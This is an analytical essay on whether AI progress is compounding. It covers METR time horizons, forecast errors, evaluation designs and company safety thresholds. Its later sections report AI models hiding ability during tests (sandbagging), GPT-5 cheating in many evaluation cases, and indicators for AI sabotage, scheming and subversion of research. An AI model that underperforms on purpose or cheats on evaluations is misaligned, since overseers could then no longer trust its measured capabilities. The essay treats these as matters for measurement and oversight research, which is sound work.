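Naam's method converts index scores to hours, which the ECI was never meant to measure. The conversion magnifies small errors because the horizon rises exponentially with the score. On Anthropic's version of the index, the old pace was about 15 points a year, while horizons have grown roughly tenfold a year since 2024. These rates very roughly imply that a five-point error would change the horizon by a factor of two, and that only an error of more than 20 points would produce a factor of 33. The 80 percent horizons used in the conversion are a bigger weakness. If METR's are about ten times too long, as Moss argued, correcting them would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to about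 3.

Naam also has almost no data from Anthropic, whose models may be well ahead of the ones he used for his estimates. This could explain why his ratio for OpenAI quadruples, from 33 to 133, when he switches from OpenAI's models to the best ones anywhere. It can't explain the ratio of 33, which is based on OpenAI's own models. Naam says Anthropic should publish what OpenAI has published, and that would be the quickest way to settle the question.

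Another possible flaw is that some of the tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to use data it has no permission to open. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, but ordinary work includes them. If 10 percent of tasks are impossible, the agent has to succeed at 89 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, which halves its 80 percent horizon on METR's usual curve. If 15 percent are impossible, the horizon falls to a quarter. At about 19.4 percent it falls by a factor of 33, and at 20 percent or more the agent has no 80 percent horizon, however capable it is.

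A modest share of impossible tasks can therefore greatly shorten the horizon measured at 80 percent reliability and could hide most of its growth. But the 50 percent horizon would shrink by a factor of only 1.6 even if 19.4 percent of tasks were impossible. OpenAI's 46 percent success on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50 percent horizon of between two and three hours. Multiplying 12 minutes by Naam's ratio of 33 gives a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80 percent, or about 26 hours at 50 percent. The gap between the OpenAI and benchmark horizons is roughly tenfold at 50 percent, compared with 33-fold at 80 percent.

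Part of the remaining gap may come from the human times. METR's testers were new to their tasks, so a job that takes them three hours might take a company's own researcher half an hour. Even after all these corrections, Naam still looks right that agents are less reliable on real research than benchmark horizons suggest. His ratios are too fragile to show by how much, and a gap in agents' current level doesn't determine how fast they improve.

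### Why a speed-up is not yet compounding

If METR is right, Anthropic now makes two years' progress each year. That could be the start of a feedback loop, or a one-time gain from a tool that makes research twice as fast. A company that replaced its slide rules with computers, for example, would have done faster research from then on, but the speed-up wouldn't have kept growing.

The table measures progress in years at the old pace. In one case the pace doubles once, and in the other it doubles every year because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

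| Year | Progress, one-off speed-up | Total | Progress, compounding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Anthropic's data reach about the end of the second year, where the two cases are identical. A larger speed-up wouldn't help us tell them apart. If AI had made research ten times as fast in a single step, we still wouldn't know whether the next model would make it eleven times as fast or leave it at ten.

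The missing sign of geometric growth is an acceleration factor that keeps rising from one generation of models to the next because the models are better. It is currently hard to separate that effect from people using the models more. When a researcher goes from using $600 of AI a day to $2,400, research may speed up even if the model hasn't changed. Growth from heavier use ends when everyone uses as many agents as the company can afford. After that, the factor can rise only if models get better or cheaper, and it will keep rising only if those gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, meaning that returns to research effort are above 1.

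The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up could also stop the rise. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR regards this as very loose evidence, but even if the estimate is right, overall progress may only be twice as fast. If staff work used to take 55 percent of the time needed to improve a model, and waiting for training runs and results took the other 45 percent, making the work 12 times faster would cut the total time by about half. Even if the work took no time at all, the whole process would be only about 2.2 times as fast as it was without AI.

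More capable AI might also shorten the waiting by choosing better experiments or needing fewer of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's redactions include the details of that analysis.

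## The record of forecasts: why growth curves surprise even those who predict them

A forecaster who believes that AI capability grows geometrically can extend the curve to predict capability at a future date, as Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, did on January 14, 2026. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because growth might recently have sped up.

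METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20 and in early March corrected its estimate of the model's time horizon to about 12 hours. Going from 5 hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and more than half of that growth had appeared within five weeks of the forecast. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She was more impressed by results on individual tasks than by the 12-hour figure, which she didn't take literally. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

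The latest measurement falls between her two forecasts. Faisal reports that METR's November results put the horizon of leading models at about a working week, or 40 hours. That is at the top of her January range, so that forecast was too low. But at the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would take almost five months to grow from 40 hours to 100, so her correction probably went too far. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime and, by ErnestScribbler's estimate, errors in the human times could be larger than the gap between 24 hours and 40.

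### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of compounding AI progress. In its scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. The two are compatible because 2027 can be likelier than any other year even when a later date is more likely than not.

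In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July as more data came in. At 75 percent, the world had taken fifteen months to get about as far as the scenario did in eleven, so the scenario was only a few months ahead of events.

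Their forecasts have since changed a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives an earlier date than before for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The later forecasts in the table are for a harder milestone, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

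| Date of forecast | What AI replaces | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Software engineers | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Software engineers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Researchers | 50 percent chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Researchers | 2027 (all the forecasters) |

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the last revision. From it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario was therefore too slow on the quantity that matters most for compounding, although it was too fast on most measurable quantities. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November.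 They considered several explanations for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

They then kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027 for replacing researchers. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date depends on treating METR's guess as a fact. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and someone who had thought 1.7 very unlikely would normally favour the lower part of that range. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates were later.

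### Panels, surveys and company leaders

Cotra and the AI 2027 forecasters, who study AI for a living, expected fast progress, but broader groups mostly expected less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares results with several sets of forecasts, including those of LEAP, a panel made up of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

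| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32 percent (Todd, higher than most) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23 percent (Todd, well above average) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
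| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4 percent (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First AI solution of an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers and was wrong by 28 years. Todd had given the event a 7 percent chance by December 2027. Williams reported that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

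These six errors were all in the same direction, but they aren't independent evidence. The tests of mathematics, programming and task length all benefited from the same training methods, so one underestimate of those methods could produce several errors. Todd also found that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now. They underestimated AI's test performance, and how much people would pay for it, more than they underestimated its effect on the economy.

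Heads of AI companies, by contrast, tended to be too optimistic, though only slightly by Todd's reckoning. What they expected within six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a worse record, with one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce that year. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 also failed, though Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code at his own company by May 2026. The site collects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so its success rate is a poor guide to forecasters in general.

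Researchers have also expected too much. According to ryan_greenblatt, there were reasonably compelling arguments in early 2025 for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. The August figure was about 3.5 times too high but only six months too early. When growth is fast and exponential, a large error in level corresponds to a small error in time, so a forecast can look terrible or quite good depending on which we measure. For example, less than three months of growth separates Cotra's January median of 24 hours from a working week.

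A forecast can also underestimate how well AI systems will do on a test while overestimating how well they will do the work the test is meant to represent. Naam makes this criticism of horizon extrapolations, and Hong found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### Underestimating exponential growth

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people extrapolate exponential growth badly. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series of numbers, or graphs of them, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Often two thirds gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Errors were larger when growth was faster, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve the answers. In 1978, Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more data points didn't help either.

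The error persists when people have money at stake. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about compound growth. They estimated that about a third of participants ignored compounding completely, as if interest never earned interest. A simple graph didn't correct the mistake.

Todd describes making a related mistake with benchmark scores, which is to dismiss a rise from 2 to 4 percent as trivial and expect 6 percent next. If the score is doubling, that rise is proportionally the same as a later one from 10 to 20. Four more doublings would take the score from 4 percent to 64, while adding two points each time would take it only to 12.

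This bias probably explains some of the public's surprise, but it can't explain Cotra's error, because she calculated what the trend implied instead of judging it by eye. The AI 2027 forecasters did the same, but even a correct calculation depends on the growth rate the forecaster chooses.

### Small errors in the doubling time

The table shows how much a quantity grows at four doubling times. METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, and its latest estimate is 3.6 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues used a median of 5.5 months until April 2026, when Kokotajlo changed his median to four months.

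| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 5.5 months | 2.1-fold | 4.5-fold | 21-fold |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 102-fold |

A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true figure is 3.6 will be too low by a factor of less than two after six months, but by a factor of more than nine after two years. The two-year forecast, at about 11 percent of the correct value, is nearly as far off as the typical answer in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment, even though this forecaster has no bias toward underestimating exponential growth. Even shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6, a difference well within the disagreement among careful analysts, makes the two-year result 59 percent larger.

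In January 2026, nobody could be sure which growth rate to use. Opus 4.5, at five hours, had come out about thirteen months before the end of 2026. Its successors would reach about 18 hours by the end of the year if the doubling time was seven months, and about 61 hours if it was 3.6 months. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was a compromise, closer to the older seven-month trend. Todd says he also often placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

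Such compromises are reasonable, but they make a large error very likely. If growth over two years will be either 11-fold or 102-fold, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 33-fold, which is off by a factor of about three either way. A wide range or two scenarios would describe the forecaster's beliefs better than one number. A run of misses in the same direction is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems, because the forecasters may all have hedged against a slowdown that didn't happen.

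The doubling time has a similar effect on predicted dates. Suppose AI can take over coding once its 80 percent horizon reaches one working year, or about 2,000 hours, and that the horizon is now three hours. That leaves 9.4 doublings, which would take 52 months at 5.5 months each but 38 months at four. Kokotajlo and colleagues also report that Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, which removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month rate. Their predicted dates are earlier than this arithmetic gives because their model allows growth to speed up.

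Nobody knows the right threshold, and perhaps no finite horizon is enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this uncertainty a huge weakness of forecasting from time horizons, along with the disagreement over whether horizons will grow super-exponentially. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, so engineers who work 1.5 times as fast with AI would work 2 times as fast after one doubling, 3 times after two and 5 times after three. The speed-up is closer to what they want to predict, but companies' estimates of it come largely from their own staff, who may overestimate it.

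### When usefulness arrives suddenly

An agent that improves smoothly can still go abruptly from useless to useful for a particular job. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours, and the job fails if any task fails. On METR's usual curve, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of H hours completes one eight-hour task with probability 1/(1 + 8/H). If the ten results are independent, it completes the whole job with probability [1/(1 + 8/H)]^10.

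| Horizon, H | Success on one task | Success on the whole job | Average number of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50 percent | 0.1 percent | 5 |
| 16 hours | 67 percent | 1.7 percent | 3.3 |
| 32 hours | 80 percent | 11 percent | 2 |
| 64 hours | 89 percent | 31 percent | 1.1 |
| 128 hours | 94 percent | 54.5 percent | 0.6 |

After one doubling, the agent still fails at 98 percent of jobs, and a manager who tried it then might reasonably decide that AI can't do this work. After three more doublings, it succeeds more often than not. At 3.6 months per doubling, the four doublings take a little over fourteen months. Someone who watched only the success rate would see almost no change for the first few months, though the agent was improving at the same rate throughout.

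The change is more gradual if a person can check every task and redo the failures. That person has five tasks to redo at first, then about three, then two, so the agent saves time from the beginning. The change is also more gradual if failures cluster. If some jobs suit an agent and others don't, it will complete far more than one job in a thousand at the eight-hour horizon. An abrupt change is therefore most likely in long work that an agent has to do alone, which is the kind of work it would need to do to gather resources without help.

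AI may also have sped up research earlier than forecast. At the start of 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI would make research at AI companies about twice as fast once horizons reached six months of work, in early 2028. In October 2026, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had already roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Public models then had a horizon of about a week, roughly one twenty-fifth of six months. Anthropic's internal models may have been better, but to reach six months they would have had to be almost 17 months ahead of the public ones. Unless METR's estimate is far too high, AI became useful for research at a much shorter horizon than the essay assumed.

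Cotra describes another way AI's usefulness could jump. People can rarely split a one-hour debugging task, but they can divide a month-long project into parts, and nearly always divide projects that take years. If AI can do the same, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others completing the parts. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

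One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to finish it. Suppose a task that takes one person 40 hours also takes a team 40 hours, but a team of ten can finish a 2,000-hour project in 320 hours. An agent whose horizon grows from 40 to 320 hours in team time has doubled it three times, while its horizon in one person's time has grown 50-fold. In the version of her essay cross-posted from the blog Planned Obsolescence, she adds that if her colleague is right, one-person horizons should start growing super-exponentially at about this point. She put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at 10 percent, and for the first time saw no solid trend that could rule it out.

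### Releases, hidden models and exhausted tests

Forecasters predict a smooth curve, but companies release models one at a time. If horizons double every 3.6 months and a new leading model arrives every three months, each release raises the best horizon about 1.8-fold, and it stays there until the next release. A forecaster who is right about the trend can therefore miss by almost that factor, depending on whether a model comes out just before or just after the chosen date. Results also lag releases, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and it publishes results only for public models. In mid-2026 it had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

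Companies use some of their best models internally before releasing them, or never release them at all. If a company has had a model for 3.6 months before the public gets it, its researchers are working with twice the horizon that outsiders can measure. A constant delay shifts the public curve without changing its slope, but if the delay grows, public progress seems to slow while internal progress continues, and the next release looks like a leap. This matters most when AI improves AI in a loop, because the unreleased models do the research.

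Fast growth also leaves too few tasks hard enough to measure it. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in its January revision. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. Understanding AI pointed out that without enough harder tasks, nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. More than six months passed between METR's May warning about horizons above 16 hours and its results from longer tasks. At the current rate, horizons more than triple in that time, and for most of the year nobody could properly check a forecast such as Cotra's.

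Longer tasks solve this problem only for a while. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a test that now needs 40-hour tasks will need tasks of about 4,000 hours in two years. Each would take one person two years of full-time work. At $120 an hour, having four people attempt one such task would cost almost $2 million, and if they started today, they would finish at about the time models could do tasks of that length.

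## How an evaluation could detect compounding growth

Testing AI systems on longer tasks would extend the curve of task length, but even a perfect curve can't show whether a system's gains help it make further gains. To test that, an evaluator has to change what the system starts with, or take away what it earns, and see whether its later gains change. Evaluators can do this within a single run, but they can't rerun history, so across releases they can only measure the trend. They could also run such experiments inside an AI company, but only if the company cooperates.

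### Within one run: vary the starting stake

This procedure is a suggestion based on the arithmetic of reinvestment, not a published protocol. An evaluator could give an agent a starting stake in a simulated economy and record its holdings at fixed intervals, including cash, stock, prepaid computing and running copies of the agent. If the holdings are plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, steady compounding produces a straight line, while a flat income produces a curve that rises more and more slowly.

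Geometric and linear growth are easy to tell apart only after a lot of growth. If two agents double their holdings over the same period, one geometrically and the other in equal steps, the linear one is only 6 percent ahead at the midpoint. If both grow fourfold, it is 25 percent ahead, and if both grow sixteenfold, it has more than twice as much. Gemini 3 Pro's balance grew elevenfold in the vending simulation, so at midyear it would have been about $1,650 under geometric growth and about $2,990 under flat income.

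The chart can't show why income rises, though. An agent that learns to pick better suppliers earns more each month even if having more money doesn't help it. The evaluator therefore repeats the test with a different stake. Doubling the stake doubles the absolute gain if gains compound, but not if income is flat or rises only because the agent is learning.

Doubling the stake would also double the gains of an agent that earns a return on its original stake but leaves the profit idle. To rule this out, the evaluator runs a second group of agents and removes their profit every month. If the agents that keep their profit earn more than this group, past gains are speeding up further gains. The table gives total gains after twelve months, including any profit removed.

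| Agent's behavior | Gain from $500 | Gain from $1,000 | Gain from $500, profit removed monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvests everything at 10 percent a month | $1,069 | $2,138 | $600 |
| Earns 10 percent a month on the original stake only | $600 | $1,200 | $600 |
| Earns a flat $89 a month | $1,068 | $1,068 | $1,068 |

Gains vary from run to run, so a few runs won't be enough. If gains from the same stake typically differ by a factor of two in either direction, an evaluator would need about 17 runs at each stake to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled gain. The published vending averages use five. Widening the gap between stakes reduces the number of runs needed, and comparing $500 with $2,000 would take only about six at each stake. The evaluator should also report the full spread of results and the share of runs that lost money, because a larger stake might help mainly by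 preventing bankruptcy.

Giving agents large starting stakes can also reveal a ceiling before any agent grows enough to reach it. If gains double when the stake rises from $500 to $1,000 but not when it rises from $50,000 to $100,000, growth will level off somewhere in between. The early part of an S-curve can't show that growth will level off. The same design works for resources other than money. An evaluator could give some agents the notes and programs that an earlier agent wrote, and see whether they develop further tools faster than agents without them.

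An agent might compound its money in an easy market but not against strong competitors or with weak feedback, so the evaluator should repeat the test at several levels of difficulty. The evaluator should also vary the token budget, since an agent with too few tokens may never find a profitable plan. At the end, the agent should spend its holdings on the hard task, because doubled holdings matter for that task only if they improve the result.

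A company could run this test in days, before releasing a model, so the test could give the earliest warning of any procedure here. The warning is reliable only to the extent that the simulated economy resembles the real one. Watching an agent's real holdings leaves less time to respond. If it takes two doublings to recognise the growth, eight remain before the holdings reach about a thousand times their starting level. Those eight doublings take eight months if the holdings double monthly, but only a day if copies double every three hours.

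### Across releases: fix the test and score the predictions

A trend across releases is only meaningful if the test stays the same. When a test changes, evaluators may be unable to rerun old models on the new version. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer public, some would have needed major changes to their scaffolds, and some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Evaluators should therefore archive models where possible and, after introducing new tasks, keep running the old tasks on new models for a while.

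Fixed tasks can leak into training data, so some should stay secret. If scores rise faster on the public tasks than on equally hard secret ones, leakage or deliberate practice is a likely cause.

The spending cap also needs a unit. A cap in tokens holds constant how much a model can read and write, which is best for comparing models. A cap in dollars buys more each year as prices fall, so it is closer to measuring what a system could do with a given income. Since newer models can make use of larger budgets, the evaluator should also publish a curve without a tight cap.

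Fithian compared rival curves by using proper scoring rules to score their predictions on tasks left out of the fit. These rules give forecasters the best expected score when they state the probabilities they believe. A curve that assigns 90 percent to a wrong outcome is penalized more than one that assigns it 60 percent. An evaluator could apply the same method to time by fitting an exponential, an S-curve and a super-exponential to models released before a certain date, then scoring each curve on the models released later. A flexible curve that fit the earlier models closely would score well only if it also predicted the later ones well.

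The result for one new model isn't enough to tell whether the time horizon is doubling every four months or every seven. In a year, the faster trend doubles three times and the slower one 1.7 times, a difference of only 1.3 doublings. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12.5, or about 3.6 doublings. The two trends would take almost three years to grow that far apart.

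Using several models together gives a more precise estimate of the growth rate. The table shows the estimate's 95 percent margin of error, in doublings per year, for confidence intervals as wide as those of two real models. It assumes a new leading model every three months, a steady trend and independent errors.

| Models | Time covered | Margin with intervals like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's | Margin with intervals like Claude Opus 4.6's |
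|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | ±2.4 | ±5.1 |
| 5 | 12 months | ±1.1 | ±2.3 |
| 7 | 18 months | ±0.7 | ±1.4 |
| 9 | 24 months | ±0.4 | ±0.9 |

To tell a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one, the margin has to be below 1.3. That takes about a year of well-measured models, or almost two years of badly measured ones. Detecting a change from one pace to the other takes longer, because the evaluator has to estimate both. Fitting a separate line to each period would take about 12 well-measured models spread over almost three years. In practice, errors aren't independent, because models attempt the same tasks. This can make the estimates more or less accurate, depending on whether an error affects every model equally.

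Wide intervals mostly come from having too few hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports Joel Becker of METR as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about eight or 20 hours. Adding longer tasks is costly, and Lee also expects METR to struggle to find testers for work lasting several weeks, because many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Ordinary benchmarks fail in a different way when they run out of hard questions. About 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, so scores stall near 93 percent however capable the models become. An evaluator could mistake this plateau for the top of an S-curve in capability.

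A trend that combines several companies can also seem to accelerate when none of them has sped up. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate moved towards tenfold, which would happen even if neither company sped up. The same could happen to a curve of the best available models if a faster-improving company takes the lead, so evaluators should also plot each company separately.

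This procedure gives a late warning. If the doubling time dropped from seven months to four, horizons would grow eightfold in the year it might take to notice. More frequent measurements would shorten the delay, especially if they included unreleased models.

### When AI improves AI: fourteen indicators and a missing one

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work. The last column of the table gives the paper's assessment of how practical each indicator is.

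| Indicator | What it records | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tests | Scores on work such as replicating papers and choosing ideas | High |
| Team comparisons | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Moderate |
| Oversight tests | Share of staged sabotage by an AI that the company's checks catch | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency to sabotage, scheme or cheat | High |
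| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Moderate to high |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of AI use and time saved | High |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Low to moderate |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software | Moderate |
| Defects | Share of AI's work with faults, by level of human review | Low to moderate |
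| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts to undermine research | Low to moderate |
| Researchers | Headcount, seniority and spread of performance | Moderate to high |
| Use of computing | How the company divides computing among research activities | Relatively straightforward |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Relatively straightforward |
| Permission lists | What AI may do, and with how much human approval | Among the easiest |

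Several of these metrics measure oversight rather than growth. The important ones for compounding measure how much research AI does, how much computing it uses and how much progress results. Chan and colleagues recommend using them together, because a change in any one of them could have other causes. For example, they expect human labour to become more valuable before automation is complete, so a company's headcount could keep growing while AI took over most of its research.

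Generation time isn't on the list, and the doubling time can't replace it, as Ord showed. A six-month generation that quadruples capability has the same doubling time as a three-month generation that doubles it. To record the generation time, a company could log when its AI helped find an improvement and when its researchers began using a model that included it.

The returns to research effort are the hardest quantity to measure, because effort now includes AI labour, which has no agreed unit, and because apparent efficiency depends on the scale of the training run. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind current language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. So a company that only bought more computers would seem to have found better algorithms. Measuring efficiency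 at several fixed scales would show that the gain came from scale.

A one-off improvement could make all the indicators rise, so even together they can't establish compounding. A suggested experiment tests for it using the logic of the stake test, with models in place of money. The company randomly assigns similar research projects to teams that use either its newest model or the previous one, with the same number of tokens and the same computing power for experiments. It repeats the comparison for every generation. If each new model makes the teams 30 percent faster than the one before, the speed-up reaches 3.7-fold after five generations. If the advantage shrinks towards zero, the speed-up is levelling off. Fixing the number of tokens separates the effect of better models from that of heavier use, which company usage figures can't do. The company would also have to check that faster projects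 led to faster overall progress, since new ideas may be getting harder to find.

### Thresholds for acceleration

An indicator is more useful as an alarm if someone has decided in advance what value should trigger action. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on productivity and the use of AI in research, but neither has proposed values that would trigger limits.

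Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a threshold for the overall pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions, in force since July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing or other inputs. In its filing for a public share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it.

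METR's estimate of 1.9 is too uncertain to show whether the pace of progress has doubled. If later intervals are proportionally as wide, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the lower end passed 2. The pace in METR's baseline period may also differ from the fastest pace sustained before AI helped much. But the policy requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause, so waiting for near-certainty would defeat its purpose. Cotra's reading is reasonable by that standard. Outsiders would need scores for unreleased models, records of computing growth and an agreed baseline to check it.

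By April 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon also covered the risk of AI improving AI, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025).

A more detailed proposal is Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough research note. It treats AI as very dangerous if it could triple the 2020–23 rate of software progress. The warning sign comes earlier, when a company makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI, or one year's worth in six months, very likely because of AI. Companies would measure their progress every two months and pause if they saw the sign, unless they had strong protections in place.

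If growth is compounding, the length of the measuring period can determine whether the warning sign appears before the pace reaches the danger threshold of three times its old level. Suppose the pace doubles every year. It passes the threshold in month 19, but the 18-month sign doesn't appear until month 20, and a company that checks every two months might not see it until month 22. The six-month sign appears around month 15. If the pace doubles every two years instead, the 18-month sign appears about five months before the threshold. The longer period guards better against a lucky streak, but its sign comes too late when growth is fast and a warning would matter most.

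Forethought adds a second test for sudden jumps, which measures what a model can do instead of what has already happened. The company would try each new model on ten AI research tasks, with the best available tools. If the model couldn't complete five of them alone, the company could argue that it was unlikely to speed up research dramatically. The test could give a warning before anyone used the model for research, but only if a model able to triple the pace of research would be very unlikely to fail the chosen tasks.

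### Models that hide ability, and companies that hide data

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and one that deliberately underperformed could distort a trend. If every model hid the same proportion of its ability, the measured horizons would all be too short but the growth rate would be correct. If that proportion changed over time, the growth rate would be wrong too. Suppose horizons double every four months, and over one year models go from hiding nothing to hiding half of their horizon. An evaluator would then measure two doublings instead of three, and a doubling time of six months. If models later stopped hiding ability, measured horizons would jump without a matching jump in ability.

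Cheating, by contrast, makes models look more capable. METR looked for both in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 by having an AI review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically but cheated in many cases. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident in its measurements. Reviewing a model's reasoning depends on the model writing it down honestly. An evaluator could also give an agent tested in simulation a small real account, with a person approving each payment, and compare its behavior in the two settings.

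A weak scaffold can produce a similar error. If an evaluator keeps an old scaffold while companies build better ones, measured capability falls further behind real capability each year, and growth looks too slow. When the evaluator upgrades, the rise in scores looks like a leap in capability. Running the old and new scaffolds on the same models would show how much of the change came from the scaffold.

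AI companies hold most of the evidence about the loop in which AI improves AI. In early 2026, Anthropic looked for acceleration with its own research tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of that evidence wasn't public. METR later saw far more, but other researchers still can't check the parts that Anthropic redacted.

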